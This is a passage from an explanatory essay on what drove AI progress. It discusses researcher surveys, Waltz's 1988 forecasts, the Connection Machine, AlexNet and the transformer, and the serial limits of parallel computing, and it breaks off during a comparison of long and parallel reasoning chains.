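The small teams also relied on the work of many other people, nearly all of whom are missing from the author lists of the breakthrough papers. AlexNet was trained on images from ImageNet, a collection that other researchers had built by paying tens of thousands of people online to label pictures. The transformer relies on a technique called attention, which another group introduced for translation in 2014. DeepSeek built on the transformer and on years of published work from other laboratories.

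It also leaves out everyone who tried something else and failed. Suppose 1,000 teams of three each pursue a different idea, and one succeeds. The winning paper has three authors, but the field needed 3,000 people to find the idea, unless somebody could have known beforehand which team would succeed. So we can infer very little about the right size for the field from the size of successful teams. Their size does support Waltz's narrower point that a single project gains little from being large, at least while looking for the idea.

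### What if there had been half as many researchers?

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers to estimate how much less AI's capabilities would have progressed if the past decade had gone differently. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so fewer than 738 answered each question below.

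| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | Half as much, as if 500 researchers of the same quality had done the work instead of 1,000 | 25% |
| Hardware cost | The price of computing fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Training data | Half as much effort to make datasets larger and more available | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much money for academic and industry laboratories | 35% |
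| Algorithms | Half as much progress, as if conceptual insights had come half as often | 50% |

Researchers thus rated the size of their own workforce as the least important of the five inputs. Taken at face value, the median answer means half as many researchers would have made three-quarters of the progress. The losses add up to 220%, so they can't be shares of a total. A sum above 100% is reasonable if the inputs depend on each other, because halving any one of them then makes the others less useful.

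However, the comparison between people and hardware isn't fair. Respondents considered halving the number of researchers but quartering the compute a given budget could buy, because computing ends up four times as expensive if prices fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20. AI Impacts correctly described the fall in hardware prices as about half as large on a logarithmic scale, but the researcher question does not use that scale.

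Quartering hardware is the same as halving it twice, so the loss from a single halving can be roughly estimated. If quartering leaves 40% of the progress, and each halving does the same proportional damage, then one halving leaves the square root of 0.4, or about 63%. The loss is then about 37%, compared with 25% for researchers. Hardware still has a larger effect than researchers, but the gap is much smaller than in the table. The corrected figure is also close to the 35% for funding.

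The same arithmetic gives a value for λ, the exponent on the number of researchers. If half the researchers make 75% of the progress, λ is about 0.42, since 0.5^0.42 is roughly 0.75. That is close to the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for computer chess, but I wouldn't read much into the match. The calculation assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. If they do, a smaller workforce would have used up fewer of the easy ones, so λ would have to be higher to produce the same loss. Respondents also had no agreed unit for progress in capabilities, so each had to pick their own.

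The algorithm question concerns a result of research rather than an ingredient, because better algorithms are part of what researchers produce. The median respondent expected that halving the number of researchers would reduce progress by 25%, and that halving the number of conceptual insights would reduce it by 50%. Both medians could be right if half the researchers would still have had well over half of the insights, perhaps because several groups often work towards the same one.

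The phrase "of the same quality" rules out a world that lost only its weakest researchers. If each person had an independent, even chance of being removed, the chance of keeping all three researchers who developed AlexNet would be only one in eight. Someone who expects a loss of just 25% must think either that such people matter less than their fame suggests, or that others would soon have found the same thing.

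AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, more than the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and nearly identical questions. The slower fall in hardware prices again had the largest estimated effect, and Grace and colleagues concluded that respondents saw all five inputs as having contributed substantially. But opinions varied widely, and many more answers were 0% or 100% than Grace and colleagues expected, which made them suspect that some people had misunderstood the questions. An answer of 100% to the first question, for instance, means that 500 researchers would have achieved nothing in ten years.

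The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the organisers collected the answers in December 2024. They received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio's account covers dates and risks, not inputs, so the clearest figures on researcher effort are still the medians from 2022.

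These are guesses about a history that didn't happen, and expertise in building AI doesn't guarantee skill at making them. But the people making them had worked in the field during that decade, and they don't seem to have thought that progress depended so heavily on the number of researchers that a field half the size would have made none.

### What gets in the way of a project?

Gelles and colleagues surveyed researchers in the United States, mostly in June 2022, about what had limited their work. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities and most of the rest in industry. The 533 respondents were less than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the survey's contact lists, so they may not be typical.

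Survey respondents picked the project from the past five years they thought had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to its success. Only 52% said the same about large amounts of compute, and 51% about unique data. When asked what they would spend money on first if their budget doubled, 52% chose hiring, while about a fifth chose compute and a similar share chose data. The hiring figure combines two answers, one for researchers and one for programmers and engineers, so hiring's lead looks somewhat larger than it would if the survey had offered a single option.

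Respondents also rejected or abandoned projects more often because researchers weren't available, or because they lacked data, than because they lacked compute. Compute shortages were more likely to change a project than to stop it. Over the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised their plans for lack of compute, but 43% had never turned down a project for that reason.

This seems to contradict the AI Impacts survey from the same summer, in which hardware came first and researchers last. But Gelles and colleagues' respondents gave a similar answer when asked about the whole field instead of a single project. The table shows how many strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI's progress over the past decade, or would drive it over the next.

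| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents overwhelmingly credited talent for their best project, but most did not strongly credit the growing number of researchers for the field's progress. I think this contrast is the most useful result in either survey. A team may badly need one more person with the right skills, while the field may gain much less from a thousand more people of average ability. McCarthy's suspicion that nobody could say what the fundamental problems were would lead to the same conclusion. One respondent thought the field needed a greater diversity of researchers rather than more of them.

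The low score for compute in people's own projects may be misleading. The respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough in future, and Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limits progress on the largest general-purpose models. They think this affects only a small minority of researchers, but that minority could still produce most of the breakthroughs.

Researchers also choose projects that fit the compute they have. One survey respondent would have loved more compute but picked problems that didn't require it, and wrote that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" like that. Such a researcher never has to abandon a project for lack of compute, so the survey would record no constraint. Waltz similarly worried that researchers were choosing problems to suit serial machines.

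## Did parallel computers bring the breakthroughs?

Waltz expected parallel machines to change which methods researchers tried, and neural networks gained more from them than any other method. Training and running a network is mostly matrix multiplication, which splits into many small calculations that can run at the same time.

### A layer of two units

In a simple example, a layer has two units that both receive the same three numbers from an image. Unit 1 has connection strengths, or weights, of 1, 2 and 1, and unit 2 has weights of 3, 1 and 2. Each unit multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds the results. Image A supplies the numbers 2, 1 and 3, and image B supplies 5, 1 and 2.

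| | Image A (2, 1, 3) | Image B (5, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (1, 2, 1) | 1×2 + 2×1 + 1×3 = 7 | 1×5 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 9 |
| Unit 2 (3, 1, 2) | 3×2 + 1×1 + 2×3 = 13 | 3×5 + 1×1 + 2×2 = 20 |

This calculation multiplies a 2×3 matrix of weights by a 3×2 matrix of image data. It takes 12 multiplications, and none depends on the result of another, so 12 processors could do them all in one step. The products are then added in four sums of three terms each. Each sum takes two steps, because the second addition uses the result of the first, but the processors can work on all four sums at once. They therefore finish everything in three steps, while a serial computer takes 20, one for each of the 12 multiplications and 8 additions.

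The advantage grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. A computer can then total each set of 4,096 products in 12 rounds by adding them in pairs, adding those sums in pairs, and so on. With enough processors, the calculation would take 13 steps instead of the roughly 137 billion needed by a single processor. No computer has 69 billion processors, but one with ten thousand can use all of them at once. Each number is also used in 4,096 multiplications, so the computer spends less of its time fetching numbers from memory.

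Symbolic programs are usually harder to split across processors, because each step often depends on the result of the one before. But some of their work suits parallel machines well. Geller's *AI Progress, Massive Parallelism and Humility* describes a scheme that labels every concept with a pair of numbers. A cheetah is classed as an animal because its pair, 7 and 7, falls within the animal pair, 3 and 9. Updating the labels is slow on a serial machine, but a Connection Machine could increment 4,096 numbers as quickly as one.

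Parallel hardware also helped heuristic search, the method Waltz wanted to leave behind. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips to examine many positions at once. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a general-purpose computer would have to be 3,000 times as fast as Deep Blue was at ordinary work to match these chips.

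### The Connection Machine

As a graduate student at MIT, Danny Hillis conceived the Connection Machine as a tool for AI research. According to *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995), the theory was that with enough processors, perhaps billions, and the right software, such a computer might start to act vaguely human. His company, Thinking Machines, promised in its brochure a machine "that will be proud of us". Hillis also imagined a kind of public utility that would supply artificial intelligence to people's home computers.

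Each processor in the first model, the CM-1, handled one bit at a time, and all carried out the same instruction together. The Computer History Museum describes the machine as useful only for certain problems. It could not run Fortran, the standard programming language of science, or do floating-point arithmetic, which scientists need for very large, very small and fractional numbers. It cost $5 million, which few AI laboratories could afford. Thinking Machines sold seven, mostly because the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, subsidised the sales.

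The CM-2 added chips for floating-point arithmetic and sold better. Waltz, who ran the company's AI group, told Taubes that many of the first customers did most of their computing on those chips and ignored the 64,000 small processors. Rivals were building supercomputers from ordinary microprocessors. Intel's machines typically had only 32 microprocessors, The Christian Science Monitor (1990) reported, but each was many times faster than a processor in the Connection Machine. Thinking Machines eventually copied this approach for the CM-5, announced in 1991. Geller had access to a CM-5 with just 32 processors and was dismayed that the company had given up on the original idea.

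Thinking Machines' CM-5 was slower at launch than the CM-2. By then the press had revealed that DARPA had spent $55 million subsidising about 24 of the company's sales, and the government ended the subsidies. The company lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Taubes blames its managers at least as much as its technology, because they spent years arguing about which market to serve and turned down possible partners.

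A few people did use the machine for neural networks. In "Network Learning on the Connection Machine" (1987), Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce written English. They could simulate networks with up to 16 million connections, at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2, one of the fastest serial-style supercomputers. They found that communication between processors limited performance more than processor speed did. So by 1987 researchers had a neural network, a learning method and a parallel computer, but the breakthrough still took another 25 years.

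### Two national programmes

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, promising computers that would converse in ordinary language, translate, and reason from large stores of knowledge. The planners wanted a parallel machine that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, each deriving one statement from others by a rule. After ten years and more than $400 million, the engineers had built several such machines, the largest with 512 processors, and had reached the lower end of the speed target. But they had not produced computers that could converse or translate as promised.

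The project had tied its parallel hardware to logic programming, a form of symbolic AI. Faster inference did not supply the missing common sense or remove the endless exceptions that Waltz complained about. The special hardware also had to compete with ordinary workstations, which improved quickly because they sold in large numbers. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) credits the project with strengthening Japan's computer industry but finds that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during the same period.

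Strategic Computing, DARPA's own attempt at machine intelligence, ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about a billion dollars. Many in Congress saw it as the reply to Japan. According to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the agency promised the Army robotic vehicles, the Air Force an electronic "pilot's associate" and the Navy software for managing battles. The plan also called for parallel signal processors to reach a billion operations a second by 1989 and a trillion by 1992.

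DARPA had tried parallel hardware before. In 1966 it began the ILLIAC IV, planned as four blocks of 64 processors each. The price rose from $8 million to $31 million, and the builders finished only one block, which ran at about a twentieth of the speed promised for the whole machine. Nobody had given much thought to software until the hardware was ready, and writing it doubled the cost. Stephen Squires, who managed the hardware side of Strategic Computing, concluded that each new machine should introduce as few untried parts as possible, preferably one. He also paid for several competing designs, including the Connection Machine and the Butterfly, which linked up to 128 ordinary microprocessors.

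Squires's part of the programme largely worked. Roland and Shiman conclude that it moved massively parallel machines out of the laboratory and into practical use, although programmers found them very hard to use for most purposes. The AI part did much worse. Computer vision never became reliable enough for the robotic vehicle, and nobody combined the different abilities of expert systems into one general program. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's associate. Speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their targets, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. But AI researchers mostly failed to exploit the powerful new computers. A shortage of parallel hardware had not been the main obstacle, at least for the methods they were using.

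### AlexNet

AlexNet ran on chips developed mainly for video games. A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains hundreds or thousands of small arithmetic units, which draw a scene by calculating many pixels at once. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto split their network across two gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each, because it was too big for one card's memory. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through 1.2 million labelled photographs.

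In the 2012 ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses at the main object in a photograph, from a list of 1,000 categories. The AlexNet team's entry got 15.3% of the photographs wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, but even a single network got only about 18% wrong.

Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported in 2009 that a GPU could train some networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary dual-core processor. At that ratio, training AlexNet would have taken 14 months instead of six days. A patient team could have waited that long for one result, but designing a network takes many attempts. By the test of tolerable cost and time, AlexNet probably did depend on parallel hardware.

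The basic design did not depend on parallel computers. In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a much smaller network of the same type to read handwritten digits, which took about three days on an ordinary workstation. Parallel hardware made it practical to train a much larger version on much more data.

The Connection Machine was too slow to train AlexNet in a practical amount of time. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations. In 1989 a team won a prize for running seismic calculations on a CM-2 Connection Machine at about 6 billion operations a second. Even at that speed, training AlexNet would have taken two and a half years on a machine that cost millions of dollars. The ImageNet dataset used to train it also did not exist yet.

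GPUs had become cheap and fast because gamers bought millions of them. Thinking Machines never had a mass market to pay for better chips. Hillis and Waltz were right that neural networks needed parallel computers, but I think they underestimated how much price would matter. Geller made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when he thought only governments could pay for the next generation of massively parallel machines.

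### The transformer

Before 2017 most of the best language systems were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a list of numbers that summarises what it has read. It can't process word 100 until it has the summary from word 99, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in a row. Extra processors can share the arithmetic within a step, or work on other texts at the same time, but they can't reduce the number of steps.

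Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the chain in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017). Their transformer calculates how relevant each word is to every other word, then mixes information from the relevant words into each word's list of numbers. It does this for the whole text at once, using a few large matrix multiplications.

During training, the computer has the complete text, so the transformer can make all its predictions at the same time. It predicts the second word from the first and the hundredth from the first 99, with the later words hidden from each prediction. The layers still have to run in order, but a longer text doesn't need more of them. The finished system loses most of this advantage when it writes new text, because it has to produce each word before it can work on the next.

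A transformer compares the words of a text in pairs, so a text of 1,000 words requires a million comparisons, and one of 10,000 words requires 100 million. On long texts, a transformer does more arithmetic than a similar recurrent network, but it spends far less time waiting for earlier steps to finish.

The larger Transformer trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German. In 2016, Google had needed about six days on 96 older GPUs to train a basic recurrent system for English and French. Even allowing for the slower chips, that was about six times as much computing as the Transformer used. Recurrent networks could also use parallel hardware, but less efficiently.

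Vaswani and his colleagues gave the lack of parallelism in recurrent networks as a reason for replacing them. In this case, parallel computers gave researchers a reason to look for a new idea, as Waltz had expected, and not just a way to make an old one practical.

### Was Waltz right about the dates?

Waltz based his thirty-year estimate for brain-scale hardware on two forecasts that can be checked. He thought $20 million would buy as much processing power as the brain by 2012, and as much memory by around 2017.

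Waltz took his figures for the brain from Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist who wrote in the same issue of Daedalus. Schwartz supposed that each of the brain's 100 billion neurons does the equivalent of 10 million simple calculations a second, or 10^18 for the whole brain. Waltz estimated that $20 million would buy five Connection Machines in 1988, and that these would be about four million times too slow to match the brain. He then assumed that computers would become a thousand times faster every ten years, which was DARPA's goal for Strategic Computing.

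Progress was slower than that. The fastest computer at the end of 2012, Titan at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran at 1.76 × 10^16 operations a second and cost about $97 million. A $20 million share of it would have been nearly 300 times too slow. Gaming cards were much better value, at about 3 × 10^12 operations a second for $500. But even 40,000 of them, with no money left for the rest of the computer, would have been about eight times too slow. Buyers couldn't get 10^18 operations a second for roughly $20 million until about 2023, and then only with less precise arithmetic that is good enough for neural networks. On Schwartz's estimate, Waltz was about a decade too early.

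Waltz needed 4 × 10^16 bytes of memory, or 40 million gigabytes. He expected the price to keep falling tenfold every five years, from $500,000 a gigabyte in 1988 to about 50 cents. In 2017 a gigabyte of working memory cost around $6, so 40 million would have cost about $240 million, or 12 times his budget.

He was more accurate about disks, predicting in a footnote that they would hold this much at an affordable price well before 2017. By that year, they could do so for a little over $1 million. But disks are too slow to substitute well for a brain's memory. A 10-terabyte disk typically takes about 14 hours to read in full, while the brain Schwartz described uses all its connections 100 times a second.

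These results depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's capacity. Schwartz thought his figures were uncertain by a factor of roughly 100. He also seems to have miscalculated the brain's long-term memory. He allowed one byte for each of 10^15 connections, which gives 10^15 bytes, but printed ten times that. Moravec instead estimated how much computing a robot needs to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, and multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times larger. This gave 10^14 instructions a second, 10,000 times less than Schwartz's figure.

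| | Estimate Waltz used | Moravec's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Processing power of the brain, per second | 10^18 operations | 10^14 instructions |
| When $20 million could buy it | about 2023 | by 2008 |
| Memory of the brain | 4 × 10^16 bytes | 10^14 bytes |
| Cost of that much working memory in 2017 | about $240 million | about $600,000 |

So Waltz was either about a decade too early or several years too late, and nobody knows enough about the brain to say which. A bigger problem for the argument is that AlexNet needed only two gaming cards, which had about one 300,000th of the brain's computing power on Schwartz's estimate. Recognising photographs is only a small part of what a brain does, but researchers who had waited for brain-level hardware would have missed the breakthrough.

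### From two chips to hundreds of thousands

Training compute has grown quickly since AlexNet. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is about a billion times as many as AlexNet needed, or roughly fivefold growth a year. xAI's Colossus cluster started in 2024 with 100,000 GPUs, and by 2026 the largest clusters had several hundred thousand AI chips.

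Meta published enough about Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, to work out where such growth comes from. Training the largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 80 million times as many as AlexNet. Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs, compared with AlexNet's two, which accounts for a factor of about 8,000. Each GPU could do about 600 times as many operations a second as one of AlexNet's. The remaining factor of 16 or so came from training for longer and keeping the chips busier.

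Even the chips themselves got faster mostly through parallelism. The clock rate, which sets how many steps a chip can take in sequence each second, rose by less than a third between AlexNet's GPUs and Meta's. The rest of the speedup came mainly from doing more calculations at each step, often with less precise numbers. If parallel computing had stopped improving in 2012, growth in compute would have almost stopped too.

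Some breakthroughs have come largely from using more compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was a transformer much like its predecessor, but over a hundred times larger. Given a few examples in its instructions, it could attempt a new task without further training, and it did this far better than earlier models. Training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. A single processor core would need about 100,000 years to do that many, even at a generous 100 billion operations a second. A patient team could arguably have trained AlexNet without parallel hardware, but could not plausibly have trained GPT-3 that way.

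### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. The central ideas existed by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time suited symbolic AI better, and neural networks became practical only with GPUs. Waltz had made a similar point in *Connectionist Models* in 1987.

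If Hooker is right, parallel hardware helps determine which ideas succeed, but it doesn't produce them. LeCun's network fits this description well, since it existed for more than twenty years before anyone could train a large version cheaply. The transformer fits less well, because its inventors designed it with parallel hardware in mind. Suitable hardware clearly isn't enough, because the Connection Machine suited neural networks better than serial computers did and still didn't lead to a breakthrough like AlexNet.

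It's hard to test how much the lottery matters, because ideas that lose rarely get a fair trial. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a design that Hinton and his colleagues proposed to help computers recognise objects from different angles. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported in 2019 that these networks ran slowly because existing chips and software were closely tuned to standard matrix operations. Capsule networks may be a bad idea anyway, but a researcher whose experiments take ten times as long will probably give up before finding out.

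The problem may be getting worse, because chip designers now optimise their products for transformers and any rival has to compete on that hardware. Testing a very different idea might require a new chip, which nobody will pay for until the idea has worked.

But researchers can sometimes change an idea to suit the hardware. Transformers overtook recurrent networks partly because recurrent networks made poor use of parallel computers. About six years later, in 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a recurrent design whose steps a GPU can regroup and calculate largely in parallel during training. On the language tests they ran, Mamba matched transformers up to twice its size.

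## What can parallel processing not speed up?

A GPU can regroup Mamba's steps, but many calculations don't allow this. Even a small part that must run serially can limit the speed of a very large computer. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed this out in 1967 while defending single-processor machines.

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 95 of those hours are work that many processors can share. With 1,000 processors the 95 hours shrink to under six minutes, but the other five hours still take five hours. The whole job finishes about 19.6 times faster. Even a billion processors could not make it more than 20 times faster. If p is the share of the work that processors can divide among themselves and N is the number of processors, Amdahl's law is

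speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

With p at 0.95, the first 100 processors give a speedup of 16.8, and the next 900 add less than 3.

In 1988, the year of Waltz's essay, John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied that people with a bigger machine usually give it a bigger job. If the 1,000 processors spend the full 95 hours on the shared part, they do 95,000 hours' worth of work. One processor would need 95,005 hours for the whole job, which makes the speedup about 950. AI developers have mostly used parallel hardware this way, to train larger networks rather than to train the same network faster. But Gustafson's figure assumes that the serial part stays the same size as the job grows, which usually isn't true of training a language model.

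### Training happens in steps

A neural network learns from one batch of examples at a time. The computer works out how to change each weight to reduce the network's errors on the batch, then updates the weights. It cannot start on the next batch until it has the new weights. Processors can work on all the examples within a batch at once, so larger batches allow more parallel work and fewer updates.

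This only helps up to a point. Each example gives a noisy hint about how the weights should change, and averaging more hints gives a better estimate, much as an opinion poll improves with more respondents. Once the estimate is good enough, further examples add little. The batch size at which this happens is the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

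progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the hints disagree, and in this formula it equals the critical batch size. Suppose it is 1 million tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). Doubling the batch from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens nearly doubles the progress per step, from 9% to 17% of the maximum. Increasing the batch from 1 million to 10 million tokens requires ten times the calculation per step but only raises progress from 50% to 91%.

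Below the critical size, batches can be enlarged with almost no loss in performance. In an experiment in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), batches eight times as large cut training from about 40,000 steps to about 5,000 and barely changed the result. The critical size also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. One small language model trained with small batches first and larger ones later needed 43% fewer steps and ended up slightly better than the original.

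*Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of training data, and cites an earlier estimate of 0.47 for the exponent. With that exponent, ten times as much data allows batches only about three times as large, so training takes about 3.4 times as many steps, which must run one after another. The exact numbers are uncertain, and *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the 2018 theory no longer fits how developers train large models.

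### Chips that wait for data

An Nvidia H100 GPU can do about 10^15 multiplications a second at low precision, but it can read only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its main memory. To run at full speed, it has to do about 300 multiplications for every byte it reads. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that this requires matrices with about 900 rows and columns. When a developer spreads a training run over more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece of the matrices, and eventually the pieces are so small that the chips mostly wait for data from memory.

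The chips also have to exchange results. Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, and latency, the delay before any data arrives, both limit how fast they can do this. Adding connections increases bandwidth but doesn't shorten the delay. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that GPU memory bandwidth grows by two to three times per generation, while memory latency doesn't improve.

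Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that three-month training runs become inefficient above about 2 × 10^28 operations and impossible above about 2 × 10^31. The upper limit, which Epoch calls the latency wall, is fairly easy to calculate.

The layers of a network have to run in order, forwards to make predictions and backwards to work out the corrections. With 120 layers split finely across chips, each training step needs about 480 exchanges of data. At 9 microseconds per exchange, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, however many chips share the arithmetic. Three months allow about 1.8 billion steps, or about 7 quadrillion tokens at 4 million tokens a step. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model of roughly 400 trillion weights, which gives the limit of about 2 × 10^31 operations.

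If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025, the largest runs will become inefficient in late 2027 and reach the latency wall in early 2032. Longer runs would help a little, but Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months because the hardware and methods go out of date.

The lower limit is much less certain because it depends on how fast the critical batch size grows. Epoch AI's main estimate assumes growth with the cube root of model size. With the faster growth that *Power Lines* cites, efficiency would start to fall only at about 3 × 10^30 operations, 150 times the main estimate. Epoch reported both figures in the same article and does not seem to have updated them. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still cites the original limits. Electricity may run short first. Epoch estimates that the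 data centre campuses developers were already discussing for 2030 could power training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations.

Developers can also make the chips communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model for many steps before merging the results. But according to Epoch AI, using eight groups instead of one is like losing a third of the compute, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 groups suggests that training would need six times as much compute for the same result. *Agora* (2026) describes a model trained over the internet, where latency limited the training speed and extra bandwidth made no difference. It argues that latency would slow larger models less, because each chip has more arithmetic to do between messages.

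### Problems without a shortcut

The limits on training apply to one particular way of adjusting weights, and someone may find a better one. But some problems seem to be serial whatever the method.

Parallel processing can speed up some problems that seem to require working one step at a time. Imagine a million boxes, each containing the number of another box, and suppose you want to know where you end up after following the numbers 1,024 times. A single processor could open 1,024 boxes in turn. But if each box has its own processor, every processor can look up where its target box points and write down that address, which is two steps ahead. Repeating this gives addresses four steps ahead, then eight. After ten rounds, every processor has the address 1,024 steps ahead of its own box.

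Nobody knows a similar trick for Rule 110, an example from *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025). Rule 110 starts with a row of cells, each black or white. Each cell in the next row gets its colour from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours, according to a table of eight rules. Processors can fill in a whole row at once, but to find the colour of a cell in row 1,000, they seem to have to work through the 999 rows before it. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computer program, given a suitable starting row. A general shortcut for Rule 110 would therefore be a shortcut for every program that an ordinary computer can finish in a reasonable time.

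Computer scientists call such problems inherently serial. They have identified many, and a fast parallel method for one would give a fast method for all the others. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, the claim covers only the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases may be easier, and that a parallel computer may find a good enough approximate answer.

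### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, so a longer text adds parallel work but no sequential steps. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) works out which computations this limit prevents.

Merrill and Sabharwal compared the transformer to a circuit built from simple switches, each of which checks whether the number of its inputs that are on reaches a threshold. If the circuit can get wider as the input grows, but not deeper, it can solve only a limited class of problems, called TC0. They proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to this class, assuming only that it computes with limited precision, as any real computer does. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use.

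That part is proved. Concluding that some useful problems are out of reach also requires the unproved assumption that an ordinary computer can solve some problems outside TC0 in a reasonable time. Nearly all specialists believe this. If it is true, no transformer can, in one pass, reliably solve large systems of linear equations or check whether a sentence fits an arbitrary grammar.

The result applies only to exact answers on large enough inputs, and it doesn't give the input size at which a particular model starts to fail. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, so the parallelism that made transformers efficient to train would also limit how much sequential computation they can do.

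### Writing as a way to take more steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof does not cover a model that reads its own output, as language models do when they write. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model works through a problem in writing. It produces a word, adds it to the text and runs all its layers again to produce the next. Each word has to wait for the one before it, which makes writing slow but lets the model take more steps in a row. With 100 layers and 10,000 words of reasoning, it takes about a million steps instead of 100.

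In theory, longer written reasoning greatly extends what a transformer can compute. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) relies on an earlier proof that a transformer can carry out any program an ordinary computer finishes in a reasonable time, if its written reasoning can grow long enough. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

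A model can also add steps without writing them out, as a looped transformer does by sending its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it answers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) tested looping and written reasoning on tasks that suit parallel computation. When evaluating arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for 64 steps of written reasoning.

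But repeating a calculation doesn't always add useful steps. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from random noise and clean it up over many rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network used in each round is in TC0, the whole process is too, however many rounds it takes. The theorem assumes a well-trained network and an answer of fixed size. The result is consistent with earlier experiments, in which a diffusion model predicted text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

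### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues conclude from results like these that parallel compute alone won't be enough for many important problems, including reasoning, planning and physical simulation, and that progress on them will require more sequential steps. They call this the serial scaling hypothesis. They also object to reporting compute as a single number, because readers can't tell from it whether the work was parallel or serial.

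The evidence here comes entirely from reinterpreting other people's measurements. One study trained networks to control a simulated human body. A network with eight narrow layers did better than one with four layers that were 16 times as wide, although the wide network had over a hundred times as many connections between its layers. This is good evidence that depth can matter more than size, but the deeper network may simply have been easier to train.

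Liu and colleagues also cite a study of the board game Hex, in which programs played better when they searched more positions before each move. This is weaker support because more search means more parallel compute as well as more serial compute. Deep Blue's chips, for example, searched many chess positions in parallel.

The most direct evidence comes from mathematics questions, where Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck found in 2025 that one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a vote among several shorter chains that used the same total number of tokens.

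### One long attempt or many short ones?

A language model can use 100,000 tokens on a single line of thought, or ten copies can run in parallel, using 10,000 tokens each, with the answer chosen by vote. The ten copies finish much sooner.

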